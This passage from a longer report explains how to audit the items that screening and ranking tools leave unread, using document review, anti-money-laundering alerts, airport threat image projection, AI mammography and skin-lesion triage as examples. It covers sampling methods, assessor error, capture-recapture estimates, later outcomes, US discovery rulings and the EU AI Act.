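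An organisation that only has to decide whether recall is good enough may not need a precise figure. Dimm designed a test for this that can stop early. The auditor reads random items from the whole collection until 25 of them are relevant, then counts how many of the 25 the review had found. For a standard of about 75% recall, the review passes if it had found at least 24 and fails if it had found 14 or fewer. If the count falls in between, the auditor keeps reading until the sample has 50 relevant items, then if necessary 100, 200 and 400, with narrower limits each time. Dimm set the limits so that the whole test has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a review with recall below 70%, and at most a 2.5% chance of failing one with recall above 80%.

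If recall is really 90%, the test needs about 50 relevant items on average, compared with 400 for the fixed sample that Dimm uses as a benchmark. At 1% prevalence, that means drawing about 35,000 fewer random items. When recall is exactly 75%, the hardest case to decide, the test still needs 272 relevant items on average.

### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

If the ranking tracks relevance, excluded items just below the cut-off are more likely to be relevant than items at the bottom. An auditor can therefore divide the excluded set by score, sample the upper part more heavily, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

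Suppose 120 of the 200 misses are among the 9,000 items just below the cut-off, and the other 80 are scattered among the 81,000 ranked lower. The table compares four ways to divide a sample of 1,800 between the two groups. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate, roughly how far it typically falls from 200.

| Sampled near the cut-off | Sampled further down | Relevant items expected in the sample | Typical error, in misses |
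|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1,620 | 4 | 99 |
| 500 | 1,300 | 8 | 83 |
| 900 | 900 | 13 | 91 |
| 1,700 | 100 | 23 | 255 |

The first row samples both groups at the same rate. Moving some of the reading towards the cut-off makes the estimate more precise, but moving nearly all of it there makes it much worse, because a single relevant item from further down would then count as 810 misses. The last row finds more relevant items than any other, so it suits an auditor who wants examples for retraining the model rather than an estimate of recall.

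The benefit depends on the ranking. If 190 of the 200 misses were just below the cut-off, an even split would reduce the typical error to about 51. Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, extend the idea with a method that adjusts each item's chance of selection during the review. Its estimate of the number of relevant items remaining is still right on average.

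#### Tests below alert thresholds

Banks use a version of this, called below-the-line testing, to check their anti-money-laundering software. Suppose a rule raises an alert when a customer receives more than $50,000 from abroad in a week. To test the threshold, the bank lists the past year's 6,000 cases between $40,000 and $50,000, which raised no alert. Analysts investigate a random 300 as if they were real alerts and judge nine, or 3%, suspicious. The band therefore probably contains about 180 suspicious cases, and the bank can decide whether finding them would justify 6,000 more alerts a year.

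This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but it doesn't measure recall. A group that spreads its money over 20 accounts and receives $5,000 in each stays far below the band, however closely the bank samples that band. The test also covers only transactions that a scenario applies to. TD Bank's software left about 92% of transaction volume unmonitored, so most payments had no threshold to test below.

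The same thing happens with ranked documents. If the auditor in the example read only items just below the cut-off, they would estimate about 120 misses, and recall would appear to be 87%. The estimate would leave out the other 80 misses, which are also the most likely to differ from anything reviewers have seen, since the model gave them the lowest scores. An audit meant to estimate recall therefore has to give every excluded item some chance of selection, including items that failed a filter and never received a score.

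### Errors by the assessors

Assessors make mistakes too, and in an elusion test even a low error rate can badly distort the estimate. In the running example, 1,796 of the 1,800 sampled items are irrelevant. If assessors wrongly mark 1% of these as relevant, they add 18 items to the four that really are relevant. The auditor then estimates 22 × 50 = 1,100 misses and recall of 42%, when the true figures are 200 and 80%.

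The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which items were sampled, and is calculated as if every judgement were correct. For 22 relevant items in a sample of 1,800, it runs from about 690 to 1,660 misses, which excludes the true value. In simulations, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value significantly less than 95% of the time when judgements included errors. Methods that included the error rate in the calculation did better.

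Those methods need a good estimate of the error rate, which is hard to get at this level. An auditor who knows that assessors wrongly accept 1% of irrelevant items can subtract 18 from the 22 finds and recover the four real ones. If the true rate is 0.8%, about 14 of the finds are false and eight are real, so subtracting 18 would give only half the true number of misses.

The opposite error, missing relevant items, has a smaller effect. Assessors who recognise only 70% of relevant items will find about three of the four on average, which puts recall at around 85% instead of 80%. This error could be worse in practice, because assessors who see almost nothing but irrelevant documents may come to expect them. Dimm gives this as a reason for mixing samples, since an assessor may treat borderline documents differently depending on how common relevant ones are.

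The easiest remedy for false finds is to have a second expert judge every item the first marked relevant, which is only 22 items here. If the two experts' errors are unrelated, this will remove almost all the false finds. The second expert should receive these items mixed with some the first rejected. This check won't recover relevant items the first expert missed, because finding those would require someone to read all 1,800 items again.

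Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, propose a different second step. After judging the sample blind, the assessors see the original decisions, reconsider every disagreement, and log any changes. This catches mistakes, but people who learn that a review rejected a document may be inclined to agree with it, and a few changes make a large difference in an elusion test. If the assessors reclassified two of the four relevant documents as irrelevant, estimated recall would rise from 80% to 89%. Auditors who use this method should report the result both before and after the changes.

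Even careful reviewers will disagree about some documents. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each accepts no more than about 70% of the documents that the other accepts. They therefore regard measured recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate legal review. They also propose having a second team judge the same sample as the first. If the review's recall, measured against the first team's judgments, is as high as the second team's, the review did as well as people reading everything would have. They said at the time that nobody had tried this.

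### Repeating the audit

Many tools run continuously, so a single audit soon goes out of date. Ahmadia and colleagues advise retesting a language model's performance if its instructions change, the developer updates the model, or the documents change substantially. An audit done before such a change is weak evidence about what the tool misses now.

Regular audits can also reveal gradual changes, though these are hard to detect with small samples. Suppose a tool excludes 90,000 new items every month, 200 of them relevant, and an auditor reads a random sample of 1,800. The sample contains four relevant items on average. The auditor decides to investigate whenever it contains eight or more, which would suggest that misses have doubled. Chance alone produces eight or more in about 5% of months, so nearly half of all years include at least one false alarm. If misses do double to 400 a month, the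 sample has only about a 55% chance of reaching eight in any given month.

Combining three months of results helps. The auditor then expects 12 relevant items and investigates if the sample contains 19 or more. If the rate of relevant items hasn't changed, this happens less than 4% of the time. If the rate doubles for the whole three months, the auditor has an 87% chance of detecting it. Combining months delays detection, so an organisation that screens for urgent conditions might prefer to read a larger sample every month.

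Each audit needs a new random sample. If the organisation has used the previous sample to retrain the tool, testing the tool on that sample again will overstate its performance. The organisation also shouldn't repeat a failed audit until it passes, because each repeat adds another chance of passing by luck, as it does when a team keeps testing whether to stop a review. If an audit fails, the organisation should fix the cause, draw a new sample and report the results of both audits.

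### Reporting the result

A reader needs the raw counts to check an audit, as well as the percentages. For the running example, a short report could say:

- The review covered 100,000 items, of which the tool left 90,000 unread. Files that never entered the tool are not included.
- Two assessors judged a random 1,800 of the unread items without knowing which ones the tool had excluded, and found four relevant.
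- This suggests about 200 misses, with a 95% interval of 55 to 510.
- Estimated recall is 80%, with an interval of 61% to 94%. This assumes that the 800 items reviewers found are all relevant and that reviewers overlooked none of the relevant items they read.

The report should also describe the four items, explain why the tool missed them, and list any judgements that the assessors changed. Reporting only that elusion was 0.2% would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from that figure that the tool may have missed more than a third of the relevant items.

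## Auditing with planted items, a second method and later outcomes

A random sample works badly when relevant items are very rare. Suppose a tool excludes a million items, 20 of them relevant, and reviewers have found 80 relevant items among those it selected. Recall is 80%, as in the running example, but only one excluded item in 50,000 is relevant. A random sample of 1,800 excluded items has a 96% chance of containing none of the 20. By the rule of three, finding none shows only that the tool missed fewer than about 1,670 items, so recall could be from 5% to 100%. Reviewers spending a minute per item would need more than 800 hours on average to find one miss.

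Instead of running an elusion test, an auditor can plant relevant items, search again by different means, or check what later happened to the excluded items. These methods take much less reading, but they don't give every excluded item a known chance of selection, so their estimates tend to be biased, usually in the tool's favour.

### Planted items

The auditor puts items already known to be relevant through the live system and counts how many reach a reviewer.

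1. Collect relevant items that people found without the tool's help, for example through complaints or an earlier manual review.
2. Insert them as early as possible. An email should go into someone's mailbox rather than straight into the tool, so that it passes through every stage at which a real one could be lost.
3. Keep a list of the planted items, and don't show it to the reviewers.
4. At the end, count how many of them a person opened in time, and trace where the others dropped out.
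5. Withdraw the planted items before anyone acts on them, and keep them out of the training data, as with any audit sample.

Suppose an auditor plants 50 emails in the bribery case and reviewers see 40 of them. Recall for the planted emails is 80%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 90%. The interval's width depends on the number of plants, not prevalence, so it would be the same whether the collection held ten real relevant emails or 10,000. The auditor may also learn that four of the ten missed emails were in a mailbox nobody copied, which no sample of the excluded set could show.

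Planting isn't always acceptable. A fake scan takes a radiologist's time and delays a real patient, and nobody should add invented emails to the evidence in a lawsuit. Lawyers can instead use real documents that a witness has already identified, as long as they don't tell the tool or the reviewers which ones they are.

#### Threat images at airports

Airports have planted items this way for at least two decades. Screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags, but real bombs almost never appear, so an airport can't measure how many its staff would find. Software superimposes stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives on the images of 1% to 4% of bags, a technique called threat image projection. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Threat image projection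 tests people who see every bag rather than a tool that chooses which bags they see, but planted items have the same strengths and weaknesses in both cases.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. They compared the results with those of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who detected more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score.

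But screeners found only 79% of the real items, compared with about 90% of the planted images by the later part of the study. The planted images were therefore better for identifying good screeners than for estimating how many real threats would get through. The 79% figure has limits too, because the items in a covert test are also planted. The airport's own staff chose the objects and how to hide them, and a real attacker might choose differently.

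#### Why easy or familiar plants flatter the tool

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) examined why planted images might be too easy to detect. The researchers had 83 screeners search a set of bags that included 600 threat images from an airport where staff detected 88% of the plants. In about one image in six, the threat looked artificial, for instance because it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The researchers estimate that the detection rate would be only about one percentage point lower without the misaligned threats.

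The choice of bag mattered much more. The software often projected threats onto uncluttered bags or trays of loose items, where they were easy to see. A terrorist would probably pick a cluttered bag, and when the researchers left out images with little clutter, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points.

Familiarity may also have raised the scores in the study by Buser and colleagues. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each. Each object appeared in four images, from different angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The average screener saw 345 planted images every six months, so someone who worked there for all four years would have seen the same objects several times. Detection rates rose over the period, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from recognizing repeated objects.

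High scores also make planted items less informative. In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough to separate stronger screeners from weaker ones with modest reliability. In the last six months it took 189, because most screeners were scoring close to the maximum. Similarly, if a tool finds nearly every planted item, the test can't show whether the next version is better. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommended a large library of threats that represent what screeners need to find.

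Planted items give an accurate estimate of recall only if their mix matches that of the relevant items, which is hard to arrange. Suppose 700 of 1,000 relevant emails discuss payments openly and 300 use code words. The tool finds 97% of the open emails and 40% of the coded ones, or about 80% overall. If the auditor plants emails found with a similar tool in an earlier case, nearly all will be open, and recall will appear to be about 97%. Planting equal numbers of each kind would give 68.5%. To get the right answer, the auditor would need to know what share of the relevant emails are coded, but the audit is being done because nobody knows this.

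Planted items are more useful for narrower questions, such as whether the tool can find a coded email or a handwritten letter at all. The hidden sample documents in the quantile rule work much like planted items, but they are drawn at random, so they include each kind of relevant document in roughly the right proportion.

### A second method

An auditor can also search the same items again using a method that has as little as possible in common with the tool. A keyword search could check an embedding search, for example, or a person could follow up the references in relevant studies. Whoever runs the second search shouldn't see what the tool found. Reviewers then apply the same standard to everything either search found, and the auditor compares the two lists.

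In the running example, suppose the tool finds 800 relevant items and a keyword search finds 500, with 450 in common. The other 50 are definite misses, which the auditor can read straight away. The overlap also gives an estimate of the total. The tool found 450 of the keyword search's 500 items, or 90%. If it found 90% of all relevant items, the total is

800 × 500 ÷ 450 ≈ 889

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, using a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a new catch has marks.

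The true total in the example is 1,000, so recall is 80% and not 90%. The error looks worse when expressed as items still to be found. The two searches found 850 different items between them, so the estimate implies that only 39 remain, when there are really 150. The estimate is too low because both searches favour the same items, as in this breakdown:

| | Relevant | Found by the tool | Found by keywords | Found by both |
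|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed emails | 500 | 500 | 375 | 375 |
| Scanned letters | 500 | 300 | 125 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 450 |

Three-quarters of the keyword search's finds are typed emails, which the tool never misses, so they make the tool look better than it is. Estimating emails and letters separately removes this bias here, giving 500 × 375 ÷ 375 = 500 emails and 300 × 125 ÷ 75 = 500 letters. In a real review, the auditor won't know everything that makes an item hard to find, so some of the bias will remain.

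The estimate can also be too high, which happens when the two searches tend to find different items and so have fewer in common. With only 350 in common, the estimate would be 1,143. A random sample has neither problem, because the chance of drawing a relevant item doesn't depend on whether the tool found it.

#### Chao's estimator

With three or more searches, an auditor can use a formula named after the statistician Anne Chao. It needs only *f*₁, the number of relevant items that exactly one search found, and *f*₂, the number that exactly two found:

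items that no search found ≈ *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

If many items turned up once and few turned up twice, there are probably many more that never turned up. If most turned up at least twice, the searches have probably found nearly everything.

The formula comes from the Poisson distribution. Suppose the searches find each relevant item λ times on average. The share found zero times is e^(−λ), the share found once is λe^(−λ), and the share found twice is λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. Squaring the share found once and dividing by twice the share found twice gives e^(−λ), the share found zero times.

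This is exact only if all items are equally easy to find. When some are harder to find than others, the formula gives too low a number, so the result is best read as a minimum. Items that none of the searches could ever find add nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂, so they don't affect the estimate.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method so that it needs only one human reviewer. Four ranking models of different types, plus a process that picks documents at random, each propose documents to read. Each model learns only from the documents it has proposed. When one proposes a document that the reviewer has already read, the system reuses the earlier label. The system records how many of the five proposed each relevant document.

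In one collection of 2,481 documents, 120 were relevant. After the reviewer had read 500 documents, the system had found 92 of the 120: 40 through one proposer, 33 through two, and 19 through three or more. The formula gives 40² ÷ (2 × 33) ≈ 24 still to find, for an estimated total of 116, with a 95% interval of 103 to 145.

The estimate isn't always so close. Bron and colleagues simulated 2,820 reviews on 94 collections, with a target of 95% recall. When they stopped as soon as estimated recall reached 95%, they met the target in only 10% of the reviews, which fits with the formula giving a minimum. When they waited until estimated recall reached 95% even using the upper end of the interval, they met the target in 70% of the reviews, after reading 40% of the documents on average.

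Stopping after 200 irrelevant documents in a row did better in the same test, meeting the target in 89% of the reviews with about the same amount of reading. That rule benefited from a more efficient ranking, and it was unreliable in Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's simulations. Still, the comparison gives little reason to prefer Chao's estimator purely as a stopping rule. Its main advantage is that it also estimates how many relevant documents are left.

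All four models judged documents by the words they contained, so a document with unusual wording could rank low in all of them. The random picks give such documents some chance of being read, but they take up about a fifth of the reviewer's time.

#### Three AI products for brain haemorrhage

Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, compared radiologists and three AI products on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. The radiologist on call, usually a trainee, read each scan first, and a specialist read it again within a few days. The researchers later ran the AI products on the same scans. One product was Aidoc, and the makers of the other two asked to remain anonymous.

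An expert re-examined each scan on which a radiologist or a product had reported a possible bleed. Of these 385 scans, 176 showed a bleed. In eight of the 176, both radiologists had missed the bleed and at least one product had found it. Aidoc found six of the eight, and the other two products found two or three each.

| Reader | Bleeds found, of 176 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| On-call radiologist | 152 | 86.4% |
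| Second radiologist | 168 | 95.5% |
| Aidoc | 159 | 90.3% |
| Anonymous product A | 108 | 61.4% |
| Anonymous product B | 112 | 63.6% |

The weaker products still found bleeds that two doctors had overlooked, so a second method can be useful even when its recall is poor. The bleeds people missed were mostly small, shallow ones near the top of the brain.

The study didn't estimate how many bleeds everyone missed, but its figures can be used to calculate an overlap estimate. The second radiologist found all 152 of the on-call radiologist's bleeds and 16 more. The estimate from the two of them is 152 × 168 ÷ 152 = 168, which implies that together they missed nothing, yet the AI products found eight more. Aidoc found 159 bleeds, 142 of them in common with the on-call radiologist. That pair gives an estimate of 152 × 159 ÷ 142, or about 170, which is still below the 176 bleeds the researchers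 had already confirmed.

The recall figures in the table are probably slightly too high, because nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products had called negative. Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these could show subtle bleeds, though they think the risk of having missed a clinically significant one is minimal. If seven of the scans did show bleeds, Aidoc's recall would fall from 90% to 87%. An expert could have reread a random 300 of them. If none showed a bleed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 35 bleeds missed by everyone.

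### Later outcomes

Sometimes an excluded item's relevance becomes clear later. A patient whose scan the software cleared may develop cancer, or police may start investigating a customer whose payments raised no alert. An organisation can count such cases by linking its list of excluded items to later records. To do this, it needs to:

1. Keep an identifier, a date and the tool's score for every excluded item.
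2. Decide in advance which later event would suggest a miss, and how long to wait for it.
3. Search the same records, over the same period, for the items the tool selected.
4. Have an expert look again at the original item whenever the event occurs, mixed with other items so that the expert doesn't know the outcome.

The last step is needed because a later event doesn't prove that the tool made a mistake. A cancer diagnosed 18 months after a scan may have been too small to see on that scan.

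#### The MASAI trial

Breast screening programmes already collect this kind of evidence. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due. Interval cancers were the main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two screening methods (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

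The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. That is about 82 and 93 women, respectively, based on the group sizes reported in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's standard for showing that the software was not unacceptably worse, but it doesn't show that the software reduced interval cancers.

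Recall rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant rise. These figures imply that screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the software group, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that wouldn't have appeared until after the follow-up ended, if ever, and finding those raises measured recall without preventing an interval cancer.

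Radiologists still read every scan in the MASAI trial. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each scan with a low or intermediate score, and two read each scan with a high score. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. The trial therefore supports replacing a second reader with software, but it provides no direct evidence about leaving scans unread.

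*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked at that question using past scans, in a sample with far more cancers than normal screening would have. If nobody had read the scans that the software scored 5 or less out of 10, radiologists would have read 54% fewer scans. They would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they had found at screening, or 1.6%. The unread scans would also have included 74 of the 305 from women who later had interval cancers. Radiologists had already missed those cancers, so the software would not have caused the misses, but it would have removed any chance of a better reader spotting them.

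#### Patients cleared by DERM

DERM, software from the London company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. Some UK hospitals use it for patients whose family doctors suspect skin cancer. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports on its use at two NHS sites, using data from the company's own monitoring. The paper concludes that DERM performs well enough that hospitals could stop the second reading of lesions it rates as low-risk.

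In a commentary on the paper, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out that the company changed the algorithm partway through data collection. Results that combine both versions don't show exactly how the current one performs.

*Response*, from the team behind the paper, reports that DERM exceeded its targets, including one of at least 95% recall for melanoma. The data covered 14,500 patients and 8,500 lesions with a known outcome, more than 1,100 of which were malignant. *Response* accepts in part that missing outcomes could have biased the results, but argues that this doesn't substantially undermine them.

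The effect of missing outcomes on measured recall depends on which ones are missing. Suppose software flags 950 of 1,000 cancers and clears the other 50, for a true recall of 95%. If the hospital eventually learns the outcome for 90% of the flagged cancers but only 40% of the cleared ones, its records show 855 flagged cancers and 20 cleared ones, and recall appears to be 97.7%. This is verification bias again, and having many known outcomes doesn't remove it.

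The second reading of low-risk lesions helps to fill this gap, because it can catch a missed cancer within days. However, the second reader sees the same photograph and may agree too readily with a low-risk rating, as radiologists did with false "normal" labels. If the NHS stops second readings altogether, it may learn of a missed melanoma only when the patient returns or a cancer register records it. Keeping the second reading for a random share of cleared lesions would save most of the work and still provide evidence about misses.

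#### Delay, incomplete records and harm already done

Outcomes can take years to arrive. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. By then a hospital may be using a newer version of the software, or have different patients. An audit that waits longer finds more of the misses, but its results are less relevant to the current tool.

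Records are also incomplete, because patients move abroad and criminals often escape detection. In document review there may be no later event to record, since a relevant email that nobody reads usually leaves no trace. An organisation that counts only the outcomes it hears about will therefore underestimate its misses, and the error will be largest for people who have the least contact with doctors or the authorities.

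By the time an outcome appears, the harm has usually happened. Of the roughly 82 women with interval cancers in MASAI's software group, 38 had a tumour that was already more than two centimetres across or had grown into nearby tissue. TD Bank reported the supposed jewellery wholesalers only after the money had moved. Such cases help an organisation fix the tool for later patients and customers, but they shouldn't be its main warning.

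### What each method can reveal

The methods can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. For example, a hospital might plant test scans after every software update while it waits for outcomes from the previous year.

| Method | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the excluded set | How many relevant items the tool excluded, including kinds nobody expected | Items that never entered the tool; very rare misses, unless the sample is huge | A wide interval, and too many misses if assessors wrongly accept irrelevant items |
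| Planted items | Which stage loses an item, including collection; whether the tool can find a particular kind | How many real items the tool missed; kinds that nobody thought to plant | Recall too high if the plants are easy or familiar |
| A second method | Specific missed items, and a minimum number of misses | Items that both methods overlook | Too few misses if both methods favour the same items |
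| Later outcomes | Misses that caused harm, including those from before the tool | Recent misses, and any that left no record | Too few misses if records are incomplete; too many if the original item showed nothing at the time |

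## What laws and professional standards require for unread items

Few laws require anyone to check what a prioritising tool left out. Most relevant laws regulate the decision made after the tool is used, so they cover an unread item only if a court or regulator treats leaving it unread as a decision. The closest thing to an audit requirement is in US litigation, where it applies only case by case.

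### The duty of reasonable inquiry in US lawsuits

When one side in a federal lawsuit asks the other for documents, a lawyer must sign the response. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer first made "a reasonable inquiry". According to the law firm Sidley, Magistrate Judge Harjani explained in an Illinois order that courts must sanction a breach of this rule. The sanction can include further discovery to establish whether poor searching left out relevant documents.

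The duty therefore extends to documents that nobody read, since an inquiry can be unreasonable because of where the lawyers didn't look. EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight* reports a case where the court found a breach because defence lawyers had let their clients run the searches. But the rule doesn't specify how to check the excluded set or what recall is high enough, and courts don't expect perfection.

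#### City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt

In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to decide whether a reasonable inquiry included sampling the documents a keyword search had excluded. The plaintiffs accused a drug company of illegally driving up the price of Acthar, a treatment for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The two sides had agreed to find documents by keyword search but disagreed about whether to sample the rest afterwards.

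The company offered to discuss adding search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that a category of documents was missing. The plaintiffs wanted the company to read a random sample of the documents that contained none of the terms, hand over any relevant ones, and then discuss whether to change the terms. The company's proposal would have worked only for gaps that the plaintiffs could guess at without seeing the excluded documents.

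The company objected that sampling would be expensive and burdensome. Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston replied that it had offered no evidence of this, and that in his experience such a sample was small for a case that probably involved millions of documents. He said the company could come back with evidence if he was wrong. He also noted that the potential damages were huge, and that the company had substantial resources and held most of the relevant information. If the sample led the plaintiffs to ask for more, he would weigh the cost again and might consider making them pay part of it.

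Johnston ordered the sample because the company had given no reason why a check that was routine for ranking software couldn't be done for keyword searches. He accepted the plaintiffs' figures of 95% confidence and a two-point margin of error, which means reading about 2,400 documents, or 40 hours at a minute each. The order set no limit on how many misses the sample could reveal before the company had to search again. It also didn't cover documents the company had never collected.

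A dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL shows that a sample of about 2,400 excluded documents can overlook relevant ones. According to FindLaw, Deal Genius handed over 54 documents in March 2023 and had to test a sample of those its searches had excluded. Sidley reports that the sample of 2,397 contained two relevant documents. Elusion, the share of excluded documents that are relevant, was therefore below 0.1% in the sample. At O2COOL's request, Deal Genius then ran one more search on the excluded set and found 28 documents, all of which it judged relevant. That was more than half the number it had originally produced.

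#### Generative AI and the 2026 orders

In early July 2026, the federal court for the Northern District of California issued three orders that differed on how much a party must reveal about its review.

In the first, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, 25 search strings selected 204,444 documents, and a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, then decided which were relevant. People checked samples from each of the tool's categories. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of human checkers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). The parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using such software. Courts also disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for evidence about how the other side searched, unless there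 is a specific sign that something is missing.

The plaintiffs had also asked Beeler to ban the search strings. She declined because they hadn't shown that any string was too narrow, and because running the tool on everything would have meant processing several terabytes. But she ordered the two sides to discuss the strings.

ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the party doing the review has the data to measure elusion. The other side must therefore show a gap in the production before it can obtain the figures that would best reveal it. It can look for missing email threads or compare the production with documents from other sources, but these checks find only missed documents that left a trace elsewhere.

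Two lawyers at DLA Piper (2026) call *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role, but none of the plaintiffs' requests challenged the tool's use, so Beeler didn't have to decide whether its recall was good enough. The checks LinkedIn described covered only documents the tool had read, not those the search strings had removed. The plaintiffs in *Rockford* were in a stronger position because they asked for their sample while the parties were still negotiating the search procedure.

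In the second case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspected Uber of defining relevance too narrowly, because Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents relevant. Uber replied that its search terms were broad. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson saw no way to settle this without data. He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant when they first trained the ranking model. This sample tests the reviewers' judgement rather than the excluded set, but it can expose a consistent error before the model repeats it across the collection. Hixson refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the deadline was 11 days away.

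In the third case, *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed to far more disclosure than Beeler had been willing to order. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the terms. A side that uses AI must disclose its prompts, any prior filtering, which file types the AI can't read, and how it will review those files. It must also sample the documents that the AI excluded, and elusion must not exceed 3%. Kelly Twigger, who discusses such cases on a podcast, said that when she read the terms, she thought she would never agree to any of them.

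A review can meet the 3% limit and still miss most of the relevant documents. If it found 800 relevant documents and left 90,000 unread, 2,700 of them relevant, it would pass with 23% recall. Requiring a minimum recall would protect the other side better.

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, an exhaustive list covering eight areas. The list includes software that filters job applications, prioritises emergency calls or triages emergency patients. It also includes tools that help judges to research and apply the law, but not a law firm's software for sorting a client's emails or a research team's software for screening abstracts. Medical devices that are not on the list, such as scan-triage software, are also high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess them.

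#### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A system on the list can still be exempt from the category. The exemptions in Article 6(3), whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include narrow procedural tasks and tasks that only prepare for a person's assessment. The provider decides whether its system is exempt and must document that decision. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives "indexing, searching, text and speech processing" as examples of preparatory functions, on the ground that their output has very little effect on the assessment that follows. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate them automatically.

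There is a good case for exempting search. Nearly every office that handles applications or case files uses it. Without an exemption, suppliers of ordinary file-search software would face the same testing and paperwork as makers of software that rejects applicants. The official who uses the search still makes the decision, can search again, and can open any file the search didn't return.

But the recital's reasoning holds only if the official reads much the same material with or without the search. Suppose an official checks a disability claim against a 300-page file, and a search for "disability" misses a doctor's letter that says "impairment". The official then assesses the claim without the evidence that would have changed the result, and refuses it. The official could search again, but so could the lawyers in the STAIRS experiment, and they stopped after finding 20% of the relevant documents.

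The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) narrowed the exemption. A preparatory function linked to a high-risk system qualifies only if it is genuinely separable from that system and doesn't "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" the examination of an individual case. Providers can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, or just by requiring human involvement.

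On that wording, the search of the disability file might well lose its exemption, since it determined what the official read. The wording is still open to argument, because the harm came from a letter that the search left out of its output. The supplier also has to classify the software before selling it, at a point when it may not know how well the search will perform on an official's files or whether the official will read anything else.

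Companies have less room to argue that their hiring tools are not high-risk. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the draft guidelines treat software as high-risk if it ranks or scores candidates or searches social networks for them. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that the draft classifies analysing and filtering applications as one continuous high-risk activity when this may restrict access to jobs. The guidelines are not binding. In *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), EU AI Regulation Decoded expects the final version by the end of 2026.

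#### Human oversight and the new dates

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, guard against relying on it too much, and override its output. Article 15 requires the provider to state how accurate the system is.

These duties help when someone looks at an item. A recruiter can override a rejection only after opening the application, and the Act doesn't expressly require employers to read a sample of rejected applications. An employer that never read a sample would find it hard to show that its oversight was effective, but a regulator or court would have to interpret a general duty to find that oversight inadequate.

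These duties do not apply yet. For systems on the list, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026).

### Automated decisions in European and UK data law

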